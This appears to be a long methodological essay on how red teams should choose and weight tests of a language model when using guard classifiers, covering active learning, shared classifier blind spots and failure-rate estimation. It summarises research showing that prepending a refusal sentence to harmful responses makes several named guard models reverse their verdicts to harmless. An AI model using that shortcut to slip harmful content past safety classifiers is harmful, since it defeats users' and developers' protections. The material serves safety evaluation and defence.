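| Anywhere, at random | 93 | 87 |

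When failures are rare, even a good judge produces mostly false reports. A much smaller share of reports are false in the disagreement region because it contains many more real failures. But this assumes that the judge is equally accurate everywhere. If the prompts the classifiers disagree on also tend to produce responses that are hard to judge, false reports will be concentrated in that region. At a false-report rate of 20%, the region would produce 480 false reports.

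### Learners that may abstain

A learner that is allowed to answer "don't know" can avoid using hundreds of labels on inputs whose labels are close to a fair coin flip. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* presents an algorithm that abstains only on such inputs and needs exponentially fewer labels than random labelling or active learning without abstention. Abstaining also avoids what the paper calls "noise-seeking", the tendency of active learners to keep querying the inputs with the least predictable labels.

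The saving is easiest to see when an abstention counts as a fraction of an error. When labels are evenly split, a guess is wrong half the time. If an abstention counts as 0.45 of an error, abstaining is better than guessing whenever the share of unsafe labels is between 45% and 55%. Suppose the true share is 50.5%. A learner that must answer needs about 27,000 labels to identify the better answer with 95% confidence. A learner that may abstain only needs enough labels to see that the share is near one half. About 400 labels give a margin of error of five percentage points, and that number does not grow as ε falls.

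In Zhang and Chaudhuri's method, by contrast, the learner responds to an abstention by requesting a label. A red team could use both kinds of abstention in sequence. It would test a prompt when it lacks evidence, then stop testing prompts of that kind once the labels turn out to be evenly split.

### Missing evidence or an unclear policy

Two guard models can disagree on a prompt for different reasons. They may never have seen a request in that language or with that disguise, and may have generalised differently from their training data. If both predict whether the target model will fail, one clear test result shows which was right. They may also disagree because the safety policy doesn't specify whether the content is allowed. For example, the policy may ban help with cyberattacks but not mention working attack code for a flaw fixed ten years ago. Running the prompt then shows whether the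 target model writes the code, but not whether writing it counts as a failure.

In Ding and colleagues' benchmark, switching from the strict policy to the loose one reverses the label of one item in four. The share is likely to be lower in ordinary use, because half of the benchmark's items are harmful. But a red team that picks prompts on which a strict and a loose classifier disagree will collect exactly the items whose labels depend on the policy, such as Qwen3Guard's "controversial" prompts. DHM gathers more labels as it goes and can eventually infer some of the answers, while a fixed pair of guard models will keep sending the same kind of prompt to the judges.

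A guard model's probability doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If the model is calibrated, half the prompts it scores at 50% are unsafe. That could be because half are clearly unsafe and the model can't separate them from the rest, or because every one is borderline. In the first case, judges will agree on each response and testing will show which prompts are unsafe, but in the second they will keep disagreeing.

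Calibration on ordinary prompts also doesn't protect against an attacker. If 2% of the prompts that a guard model scores at 2% are unsafe, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but an attacker can send only the unsafe ones. A team would then rule out the prompts the attacker is using because their scores are low.

A small pilot can show which kind of disagreement a team has. The team could take 100 prompts from the disagreement region, collect three responses to each, and have three judges label every response independently. If the judges agree on each response but responses to the same prompt get different labels, the target model is inconsistent, and sampling more responses will measure how often it fails. If the judges split over the same response, sampling more will not help. Instead, the judges should reread the policy and name the rule they applied, which will remove most careless mistakes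 but leave disagreements caused by gaps in the policy.

The pilot takes 300 responses and 900 judgments, which is a lot for a team that can run 3,000 tests. It is worth doing if unclear policy is common. Whoever is responsible for the policy can decide the question about old attack code once, and the team can then relabel every response of that kind it has already collected. Those prompts need no new tests, so the team can use its remaining tests on prompts where a response would settle the disagreement.

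## Failures that both classifiers call safe

The disagreement rule never selects a prompt that both classifiers call safe, so testing can't find the failures among those prompts. The invented pool contains 920 such failures, about 3% of all failures. They matter despite their small share because a developer who relies on the two classifiers has no defence against them.

These failures are an example of sampling bias, which Dasgupta considers the most fundamental challenge in active learning. A learner that chooses its own tests builds up a set of labeled prompts that no longer resembles the pool, so a classifier can fit every label and still be wrong about a whole kind of prompt.

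### Four groups on a line

Dasgupta's example puts the inputs in four groups along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the pool. In red-teaming terms, suppose the target model handles the first group safely but fails on all of the second, the upper half of the third and all of the fourth. The learner can use only one cut-off and calls everything below it safe. The best cut-off lies between the first two groups. Its only mistakes are false alarms on the safe half of the third group, which is 2.5% of the pool.

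The learner starts with a few random tests, places its cut-off between the passes and the failures, and then always tests the prompt nearest the cut-off. If it starts with ten tests, they all come from the two large groups about a third of the time. The first cut-off then falls in the third group, near the middle of the line, and so does every later test. The cut-off settles halfway through that group, where it fits every label the learner has collected. But the learner calls the whole second group safe, although every prompt in it is a failure. That group is 5% of the pool, and further tests will not correct the mistake.

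Cohn and colleagues saw the same thing in their triangle experiment when a single network chose its own queries. The initial random sample contained no point from the right-hand triangle, and the network still missed it after ten rounds of queries and retraining. They warn that this can happen whenever the initial sample omits part of what the learner has to find.

### Why a trained pair loses the version space's protection

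DHM, the noise-tolerant version of CAL, avoids this problem. After the same ten tests, every cut-off between the two large groups is still a candidate. The candidates disagree about both small groups, so DHM requests labels in both. It also labels every prompt it draws, by request or by inference, so the set on which it compares cut-offs keeps the proportions of the pool. Some inferred labels may be wrong, but all the remaining candidates agree with them, so a wrong label adds the same error to each candidate and doesn't change their ranking.

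CAL itself is less reliable here because no single cut-off fits all the labels. If it draws a prompt from the safe half of the third group before any from the second, it discards every cut-off below that prompt and classifies the second group as safe. The second group is twice as large as that safe half, so this happens a third of the time.

A pessimistic and an optimistic classifier at the true extremes would avoid the trap too, because both small groups would lie between their cut-offs. An SG-network is trained towards these extremes, but ordinary guard models are not. Suppose one guard's cut-off is just below the third group and the other's is just above it. The guards would disagree only about the third group, and both would call the second group safe. Testing and retraining would move both cut-offs to the middle of the third group, which gives the same 5% error as before.

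Labels from the disagreement region can sometimes correct mistakes on prompts that both classifiers wrongly call safe, but only if the two groups of prompts share some features. If the target model fails on prompts in an unusual language that no prompt in the disagreement region uses, testing there is unlikely to reveal the failure.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, do not reliably disagree about inputs unlike anything in their training data.

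### Blind spots in current guard models

Two classifiers are likely to miss the same failures if their training data share a flaw. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, found such a flaw in two widely used training sets. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 responses that refuse a harmful request are labeled "unharmful", as are more than 99% of refusals in GR-Train. A classifier trained on these data can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that a response is harmless, even if harmful content follows it.

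To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of harmful responses and left the rest unchanged. They tried three such sentences on nine guards. The last column below gives the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of these sentences changed the guard's verdict from harmful to harmless.

| Guard model | Harmful responses caught before the change | Verdicts reversed by a refusal sentence |
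|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.4% | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.1% | 21.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.2% | 18.1% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 76.6% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 81.2% | 6.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 71.3% | 5.6% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.9% | 4.9% |

Refusals reversed 37.7% of WildGuard's verdicts, while neutral sentences reversed only 0.7%, so the effect is mostly due to the refusal. For the two Nemotron guards, neutral sentences had nearly as much effect as refusals. Both were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, and Aegis2 includes a wider variety of safe responses.

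The Qwen3Guard rows matter most for the disagreement rule. Loose mode accepts everything that strict mode accepts, so it also misses every harmful response that strict mode misses. With the 8B model, both modes miss 19% of harmful responses even before anyone adds a refusal.

Feng and colleagues report how often each guard fails but not whether different guards fail on the same responses. Shared errors are likely, though, because their results show that several guards have the same weakness. The results also suggest pairing guards that learned from different data. WildGuard and a Nemotron guard would probably disagree about many of the altered responses for that reason, while two settings of one guard would not. These guards were reading responses, as automated judges do, so the shortcut also affects judges. A judge that uses the shortcut could label a failure "safe" even after the team has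 run the right test.

Guards also miss a lot of unsafe content that nobody has altered. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 synthetic examples based on over 150 published safety policies. On social media content, average precision was 70% and average recall 48%, so most of what the guards flagged was unsafe, but they missed more than half of the unsafe items. Kang and colleagues call this a "conservative bias" because the guards avoid false alarms, but such guards are optimistic by the definitions used here.

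The benchmark includes a ready-made pair from NVIDIA, the cautious Aegis Defensive and the more lenient Aegis Permissive. Kang and colleagues report each guard's recall separately, which is enough to bound the share of unsafe items that both miss. If Defensive catches 36.2% of the unsafe items and Permissive catches 15.5%, together they catch at most 51.7%, so at least 48.3% get past both. That share can't exceed 63.8%, the total that Defensive misses.

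| Domain | Caught by Defensive | Caught by Permissive | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 36.2% | 15.5% | 48.3% to 63.8% |
| Education | 55.1% | 29.9% | 15.0% to 44.9% |
| Finance | 60.9% | 32.0% | 7.1% to 39.1% |
| Code generation | 56.1% | 39.6% | 4.3% to 43.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 80.8% | 64.1% | 0% to 19.2% |

The true figures are probably near the upper limits, because a permissive guard seldom flags something that a cautious one lets through. In the legal domain, a team that followed the disagreement rule with this pair would leave about half, and possibly nearly two thirds, of the unsafe items untested.

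*TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that some, including Google's ShieldGemma series, lean the other way, wrongly flagging safe content far more often than they miss unsafe content. Yet in Kang and colleagues' law domain, the two versions of ShieldGemma caught only 0% and 1.5% of the unsafe items. The same guard can therefore be pessimistic on one set of prompts and extremely optimistic on another. A team should check whether its "pessimistic" classifier is in fact pessimistic on each subject in its own pool.

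Both classifiers may also misjudge new kinds of prompt. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the 8B version of Qwen3Guard was right on 85.3% of the full test set but on only 33.8% of the prompts that did not come from public datasets.

Guards from different companies may still fail on many of the same inputs. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 general-purpose models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) note that security researchers recommend combining safeguards but had not measured whether any pair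 fails on different inputs.

A large committee may still be useful if the team tests every prompt on which even one guard dissents. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. If guards behaved similarly, all 15 would rarely be wrong together, so this approach would leave few shared mistakes untested. The disagreement region would be much larger, though, and the same budget would cover a smaller share of it.

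### How well prompt labels predict failures

A guard could judge the harmfulness of every prompt correctly and still predict poorly where the target model fails. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on 6,000 prompts from public datasets, which had labelled 53% of the prompts malicious. An automated judge was able to label 41,944 of the models' responses, and it labelled 1,535 of those (3.7%) harmful. The datasets' labels matched the judge's for only 50.5% of responses. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

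Nearly all the mismatches were malicious prompts that a model handled safely. The published totals imply that only about 35 to 60 of the 1,535 harmful responses came from prompts labelled benign. So the datasets' labels produced very many false alarms but missed few failures. They missed few partly because the judge counted a response as harmful only if it complied with a malicious intent, which a benign prompt rarely has.

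Classifiers that had to work out the label from the prompt missed many more failures. On the 6,998 test responses, WildGuard flagged the prompts behind 84% of the harmful ones, Llama Guard 73%, and a smaller model called LAYA 37%. WildGuard's recall and precision imply it flagged about half of the test cases. The other half produced harmful responses about 1.1% of the time, compared with 3.6% for the whole test set. A second classifier would flag some of the failures WildGuard missed, but the 0.1% failure rate assumed for the agreed-safe region of the invented pool may well be too low for models like these.

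Failures also depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that made at least one model fail, 159 made only one fail and 18 made all seven fail. This strengthens the case for training both classifiers on the target model's own failures. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned five classifiers on observed outcomes, four of them predicted failures from the prompt alone with 46% to 49% precision, up from 6% to 38%, but still missed 33% to 41% of the failures. The training data included the responses, and classifiers trained only on prompts might do better.

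The low agreement makes harm labels look somewhat weaker than they are. In one dataset, "malicious" means a harmful instruction, but in two others it means a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. An injection doesn't have to ask for anything harmful. The models were also fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

### What a clean random sample can rule out

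A team can look for shared mistakes by testing randomly chosen prompts that both classifiers call safe. The invented pool has 920,000 such prompts, and the table shows what the team could rule out about them, with 95% confidence, if every tested prompt passed.

| Random tests, all passed | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failing prompts this allows | Chance of a find if 920 prompts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
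| 300 | 1% | 9,200 | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 920 | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 92 | almost 100% |

Even if the team used all 3,000 of its tests on prompts that both classifiers call safe and found nothing, it could not rule out 920 failing prompts among them, as many as the invented pool contains. It would also have no tests left for the disagreement region. Reserving 300 tests is more realistic. Those tests would have a 95% chance of catching a blind spot that covers 1% of the region both classifiers call safe, but would probably miss one a tenth as large.

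### Cluster sampling

A team can get more from these tests if failures occur together. Dasgupta describes an algorithm, developed with Daniel Hsu, that groups similar inputs into clusters and tests within them. It has three rules:

1. The learner chooses a cluster, and chance decides which input in that cluster it tests. The labels are therefore a fair sample of the cluster.
2. Clusters can only split into smaller ones. A label from a large cluster then still counts as a random draw from the smaller cluster that contains the input.
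3. The way a cluster splits can't depend on the labels. The learner therefore builds the whole tree of clusters before testing begins.

For each cluster, the learner keeps an upper limit on the share of inputs that its current label gets wrong. It samples more often from clusters that are large or have a high limit, and splits a cluster whose labels are mixed. A run of identical labels lowers the limit only gradually. If the first five inputs tested all pass, a failure rate as high as 45% is still within a 95% limit, so a few early passes aren't enough for the learner to stop testing a cluster.

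In the four-group example, the first split separates the two groups on the left from the two on the right. One in ten prompts in the left-hand cluster belongs to the overlooked second group, so 29 random tests of that cluster have a 95% chance of finding a failure. The learner then splits the cluster and identifies the second group as unsafe.

Dasgupta tried the method on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. The images could be divided into 50 clusters so that giving every image its cluster's most common label would get 12% wrong. The algorithm needed about 400 labels on average to find a division at least that good. However, it isn't yet clear from the theory when the method beats random sampling, or by how much.

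An error of 12% would be too high to be useful to a red team. Giving a whole cluster its most common label wouldn't help either, since a cluster in which 20% of prompts fail would count as safe. But the team could still use the search to find failures. Suppose it has 3,000 tests and divides the agreed-safe region into 200 clusters of 4,600 prompts, with all 920 failures in one cluster. Running ten tests in each cluster would take 2,000 tests and have an 89% chance of finding a failure. The team could then run the remaining 1,000 tests in that cluster and find about 200 more. If it instead ran all 3,000 tests at random across the region, it would find about three failures.

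The gain disappears if the failures are spread evenly across the clusters. That could easily happen if the team clusters prompts by topic and the failures come from a way of disguising prompts that people use for every topic.

### Searching for confident mistakes

Before language models, researchers studied the same problem under the name "unknown unknowns", meaning cases where a classifier is confident and wrong. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost contrast these with "known unknowns", where the classifier is unsure. They point out that most active-learning methods, including query by committee, are designed to look for known unknowns. This makes the methods less likely to find confident mistakes.

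The researchers paid people to find these mistakes. They had two classifiers that kept advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Workers submitted pages that they thought a classifier would get wrong, and other people checked the submissions. Workers earned more for mistakes the classifier had made confidently, up to 50 cents each.

| Classifier | Errors among pages submitted by workers | Errors in a sample spread across confidence levels |
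|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27% | 9% |
| Adult content | over 25% | 16% |

A quarter of the errors that workers found were pages the classifier had called harmless with 100% confidence. A new model trained on errors the workers found could classify others they found fairly well, so the errors had patterns in common. The same model did poorly on errors from the comparison sample, which suggests that the two methods found different kinds of mistakes.

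The payment scheme took several attempts to get right. At first, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find than hate speech it had missed, so Attenberg and colleagues had to set up a separate task for each kind of error. A red team that pays for failures could do the same and offer the largest reward for a failure on a prompt that both classifiers confidently call safe.

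Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. Their method takes the items that a classifier has confidently put in one class and groups them by their features and the classifier's confidence. It tests one item from each group, then repeatedly tests an item from the group with the highest sum of average reward so far and a bonus that is larger for groups with few tests. This favors groups where the search has found errors but still brings it back to neglected ones. Because groups can run out of errors, older results count for less as a group is used up.

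The method was tested on three text datasets and one image dataset. In the image dataset, the classifier had been trained on black dogs and on cats of other colours, so it confidently misclassified white and brown dogs as cats. The search concentrated on the groups containing those dogs and tested few white cats. It did better than selecting items at random, by lowest confidence, or by least similarity to the training data.

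The experiments favoured the method in two ways. In three of the four collections, Lakkaraju and colleagues created the blind spots themselves by removing recognisable groups from the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. The search could also test 20% of the items, which in the agreed-safe region would be 184,000 prompts. They state that no method can beat a blind search unless the available features can describe the blind spots, and a new jailbreak may well depend on something that nobody has thought to measure.

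People can supply ideas that the features don't capture. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* combines the two approaches. It derives simple rules that describe when a classifier is confident, then shows a rule to workers as a challenge. A red team could derive rules that describe when both of its classifiers predict "safe", then ask experts to write prompts that fit a rule but make the target model fail.

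Another option is to train a model to predict the guard's errors. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such predictors on data from sources not used in training. One lightweight version was 14.4 percentage points more accurate at judging whether Granite Guardian's verdicts were right than assuming they all were. For a more accurate guard based on GPT-OSS, the gain was only 1.2 points. A team could use such a predictor to rank prompts that both classifiers call safe, but it would probably help least with the best guards. It also learns from known errors, so it may miss new ones, as the guard does.

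Once a team has found a blind spot, it can retrain the classifiers to catch those failures. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) collected its guard's errors, removed those caused by wrong labels or policy differences, and generated new training examples of the remaining kinds. Each safe response is paired with an unsafe one that has similar vocabulary and length and answers the same prompt, but gives real help with something harmful. About half of the unsafe responses start with a safe passage, such as a refusal, which directly targets the shortcut that Feng and colleagues found. However, some of the errors came from the six benchmarks that the paper uses for evaluation, so better scores on those benchmarks would not show that the guard has fewer blind spots elsewhere.

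## Estimating a failure rate from targeted tests

In the invented example, 3,000 tests in the disagreement region give a failure rate of about 20%, while the true rate across the pool is 3.09%. The team can partly correct for this because it knows that the region contains 6% of the prompts, so failing prompts there make up about 1.2% of the pool. That estimate has a standard error of only about 0.04 percentage points, but it is far too low as an overall failure rate because it leaves out the 18,920 failing prompts in the other two regions. More tests in the disagreement region would reduce the standard error but would not correct this omission.

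Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that an otherwise unbiased estimate falls short by exactly the amount the ignored inputs contribute to the total, which here is 1.89 points.

### Weighting each test by its chance of selection

Importance weighting corrects for uneven selection by weighting each test result by the inverse of its prompt's chance of selection. Suppose a team tests one contested prompt in 50 and one agreed-safe prompt in 600. Each contested failure then represents 50 failing prompts, and each agreed-safe failure represents 600. The estimate is right on average because a failing prompt with a 1-in-600 chance of selection adds 600 to the count if the team picks it and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1. This works for any prompt with some chance of selection, however small, but the estimate misses failures among prompts with no chance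 of selection because the team never tests them.

In *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009) built a learner on this principle. For each new input, the learner sets a probability p, requests the label with that probability, and weights the labelled input by 1/p. It then picks the classifier with the lowest weighted error. If p never falls below some minimum, the learner eventually converges on the best classifier in its class, even when none is perfect. But a low minimum weakens the guarantee. With a minimum of 10%, the bound guarantees only that the learner needs at most 200 times as many labels as ordinary learning.

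Their own formula for p doesn't keep it above a positive minimum. It sets p to the largest difference between the losses of any two classifiers still under consideration. If every mistake counts as one error, p is 1 when at least two of these classifiers disagree and 0 when they all agree, so the formula reduces to the disagreement rule. This is harmless for choosing between the remaining classifiers, but it means the labels can't be used to estimate how often the target model fails.

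The algorithm in *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2010) always has a nonzero chance of requesting an example's label. Like DHM, it requests the label if the best classifiers for each answer have similar errors. If the gap is wider, it requests the label with a lower probability, whereas DHM would infer it. The resulting labels give unbiased error estimates even for kinds of classifier the learner never considered. A red team could use the same labels to estimate the failure rate.

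Giving a prompt a chance p of being tested that is just above zero is little better than giving it no chance, though, because the variance of a weighted result can be as high as 1/p. Suppose the team runs only 30 of its 3,000 tests in the agreed-safe region, so each one represents nearly 31,000 prompts. About 97% of the time, none of the 30 fails and the estimate is close to 3.0%. Otherwise, at least one fails and the estimate jumps to 6.1% or more. The estimate is correct on average, but its standard error is 0.53 percentage points, compared with 0.32 for 3,000 random tests.

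Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a fixed share of the tests at random from the whole pool, which keeps every case's chance of selection above zero. If the team picked 10% of its tests this way and the rest from the disagreement region, importance weighting would remove the bias, but the standard error would be about 0.79 points because only about six tests would fall in the agreed-unsafe region, which contains most of the failures. Estimating each region's failure rate separately and then weighting the three rates by the regions' sizes would reduce the standard error to about 0.3 points, which is still no real improvement on random testing.

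### Dividing the tests between the regions

Once the team treats the regions as separate groups, it can work out how many tests each should get. If a region contains a share W of the pool, its outcomes have standard deviation S, and it gets n tests, it adds W²S²/n to the variance of the overall estimate. For a pass-or-fail outcome with failure rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)).

One more test in a region reduces that region's term in the variance by about W²S²/n². If this reduction were larger in one region than in another, moving a test there would lower the total variance. The best division therefore makes the reduction equal in every region, which requires n to be proportional to W × S. This is Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) traces to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

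| Region | Share of pool, W | Failure rate | Standard deviation, S | W × S | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classifiers say safe | 92% | 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.029 | 49% |
| The classifiers disagree | 6% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.024 | 41% |
| Both classifiers say unsafe | 2% | 90% | 0.3 | 0.006 | 10% |

The region that the disagreement rule excludes as safe gets the most tests. Its outcomes hardly vary, but it is so large that a small error in its estimated failure rate has a big effect on the overall estimate.

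*Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, gives the minimum variance as the square of the sum of W × S, divided by the number of tests. For 3,000 tests, this gives a standard error of 0.11 percentage points. Random testing would need nearly 26,000 tests to match it.

| How the team divides 3,000 tests | Both say safe | Disagree | Both say unsafe | Standard error | Expected finds |
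|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole pool | about 2,760 | about 180 | about 60 | 0.32 points | 93 |
| In proportion to region size | 2,760 | 180 | 60 | 0.20 points | 93 |
| Equally | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.12 points | 1,101 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,476 | 1,219 | 305 | 0.11 points | 520 |

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that dividing tests among groups in proportion to their size is the best choice under a worst-case bound that ignores how much outcomes vary within each group. Neyman allocation takes that variation into account, so the team needs an estimate of it.

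Equal division here finds nearly twice as many failures as the disagreement rule's 600 and estimates the failure rate almost as precisely as Neyman allocation. But it leaves only 1,000 tests for learning where the boundary lies in the contested region.

### When the assumed failure rates are wrong

Neyman allocation depends on failure rates that the team has to guess before testing. Wrong guesses make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it as long as every region gets some tests chosen at random.

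Suppose the team guesses that 0.01% of agreed-safe prompts fail, a tenth of the true figure. It then runs only about 700 tests on those prompts, and the standard error rises from 0.11 to 0.13 percentage points. If it guesses 0.1% but the true figure is 1%, the standard error is 0.25 points, still lower than the 0.35 that random testing would give in that case.

Assuming that agreed-safe prompts never fail is dangerous because a team that does so won't test any of them. It will estimate a failure rate of about 3.0%, with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. With the original numbers, that estimate is only slightly too low. But if the classifiers share a blind spot and 1% of agreed-safe prompts fail, the true rate is 3.9%, and the team can't detect the error from its results.

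A small pilot can produce the same mistake. In the example, 100 pilot tests of agreed-safe prompts would find no failure 90% of the time. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no more tests to those prompts. Morikawa and colleagues measured the effect of such errors using five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%. When they estimated the standard deviations from small pilots and then applied the formula, the squared error was up to 38 times that of the ideal division. A version that updated its estimates after every result and always chose the group that looked most useful was up to 79 times worse than the ideal, while equal division was at most 49% worse.

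Their remedy is to draw a random value for each group's variability before each test, from the range that the results so far allow, instead of using the best estimate. The algorithm then tests the group where these values imply the largest gain in precision. A group with few results has a wide range, so it keeps getting tests. The squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal on the same benchmark, and within about 8% on real data, where the task was to estimate how often a classifier mislabelled online comments. Morikawa and colleagues also recommend a minimum number of tests per group, because a method that optimises one overall average may neglect a small group that matters for safety.

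### Active testing

Active testing extends this idea from groups to individual inputs, giving each its own chance of selection. In the original version, from *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021), a second model called the surrogate predicts the outcome of every possible test. The method then picks each input with probability proportional to its expected loss. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a pass as 0, the expected loss is the predicted probability of failure.

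The final estimate is a weighted average known as LURE, the levelled unbiased risk estimator, which Farquhar and colleagues devised. For a pool of N prompts and a budget of M tests, the weight of the m-th test is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where q is the chance that the method would pick that prompt at that step. If the budget is tiny compared with the pool, this is close to 1/(Nq), the ordinary importance weight. The other terms account for the fact that the team never tests a prompt twice. If every remaining prompt has the same chance, all the weights equal 1 and LURE is a plain average.

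On image-classification tasks, Kossen and colleagues needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing to reach the same precision. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, they needed about half as many as random testing. The surrogate worked best when it could disagree with the model under test. When they used one image classifier as its own surrogate, they did worse than random testing.

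They also found that a popular active-learning rule did poorly. The rule avoids inputs whose outcomes are inherently random, because more labels can't make those outcomes predictable. But those inputs matter as much as any others when estimating a failure rate.

When outcomes are pass-or-fail and failures are rare, choosing prompts in proportion to their predicted probability of failure can work poorly. In the invented example, only 3% of the tests would be in the agreed-safe region, and a single failure there would add a full percentage point to the estimate. The standard error would be 0.32 points, the same as for random testing. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is better to choose prompts in proportion to the square root of the expected squared loss. For pass-or-fail outcomes, this is the square root of the failure probability,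 and using it would reduce the standard error to 0.12 points.

Berrada and colleagues adapted active testing to large language models, where retraining a surrogate after every label would take too much computation. As the surrogate, they used a language model with a few labelled examples in its prompt, and they never updated it. Across four text-classification tasks and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in estimation error compared with random testing was 32%. Typical reductions were between 25% and 50%, and the largest was about 80%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion. It could choose the tests without any predictions from the larger model, so the team would have to run the larger model only on the chosen prompts. None of the tasks was red-teaming, and each had a fixed set of possible answers.

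The method failed in one case, a set of film reviews, because some of the labels were wrong. A strong surrogate steered the tests towards reviews where the target's answer seemed badly wrong, but often the label was wrong instead. Of the 45 reviews with the highest loss, 75% had incorrect labels. The problem disappeared once Berrada and colleagues removed the high-loss reviews.

A red team has a similar problem with its judges, because importance weighting corrects for how the team chose its tests but not for mistakes in judging them. If a judge flags 3% of safe responses as failures, the estimated rate in the example rises from 3.1% to about 6.0%, whether the team tests at random or uses Neyman allocation. But Neyman allocation makes the mistakes easier to fix. With it, the judge would flag about 46 failures among the agreed-safe prompts, only one or two of them real, and rechecking those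 46 would remove most of the error.

### Confidence intervals for tests chosen along the way

A team that adapts its tests as results come in also has to say how far off its estimate could be. The usual formulas assume independent tests, but here the choice of each test depends on earlier results. Berrada and colleagues approximated the error by repeatedly resampling their weighted results and measuring how much the estimate varied. Their 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time overall, and about 94% of the time in most runs once they had at least 100 labels. The method has no theoretical guarantee, because resampling ignores the dependence between tests.

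Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, provide one. Their method, Factorized Active Querying, starts with older models' results on the same questions and uses them to predict how a new model will do on each one. Its estimate has two parts:

- the average prediction over all N questions;
- a correction from each tested question, equal to the actual outcome minus the prediction, divided by Nq.

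The corrections keep the estimate unbiased even if the predictions are bad. More accurate predictions make the corrections smaller and the interval narrower. The best selection probability for each question is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is Neyman allocation applied to single questions. The method also spreads a small share of the probability evenly across all questions so that no question's chance gets too close to zero. A share of 5% worked well throughout.

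Wu and colleagues tried this on about 2,200 newer models, using the results of 2,200 older ones as history. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, 1,500 questions chosen this way gave an interval about as narrow as 7,500 random ones would. The 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, though at the smallest budgets they fell short of that rate by less than one percentage point.

The gain depends on which older results are available. It was modest when the method had only 0.1% of them. When they came from a different benchmark, using the method was equivalent to asking at most 1.32 times as many random questions. Wu and colleagues expect no gain without older results or other useful information. A red team might use results from earlier versions of its target model if it ran those versions on the same prompts.

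The guarantee is also approximate and improves as the number of tests grows. One simple bound that holds for any number of tests gives an interval of plus or minus 157 percentage points after 1,200 labels, which is useless for a rate between 0% and 100%. Large-sample intervals are particularly risky when failures are rare. With Neyman allocation in the example, the team would find no failures in the agreed-safe region 23% of the time. Its estimate would then be about 3.0%, with a standard error of 0.08 points, calculated as if no prompt in that region fails. But even after 1,476 passes, the region could still contain about 1,870 failing prompts, which would add 0.19 points to the failure rate. The team should add an allowance of that size to the upper end of its interval.

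Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive similar large-sample intervals for LURE and for their own estimator, which also uses easily computed predictions for the whole pool. On two image datasets, plain LURE did worse than random testing, probably because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly, which affected their estimator less. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives intervals that remain valid however often the team checks its results, so the team can stop testing as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Most other intervals require the team to fix the number of tests in advance.

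A team can measure very low failure rates if the failures share a visible feature. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, note that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes about 10 million random tests. They took school maths problems and created about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. For one problem, 81% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, came from versions with the number 35 in a particular place. Their method samples more heavily from values that have caused errors, then reweights the results so that every version counts equally. On that problem, it needed 156 times fewer model runs than random sampling.

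The method still requires a long search for a first failure. If a round of sampling finds no errors, the method has no basis for adjusting and continues as before. Kim, Gu and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem where errors were too rare to measure within their budget.

### Why the pool's failure rate isn't an attacker's success rate

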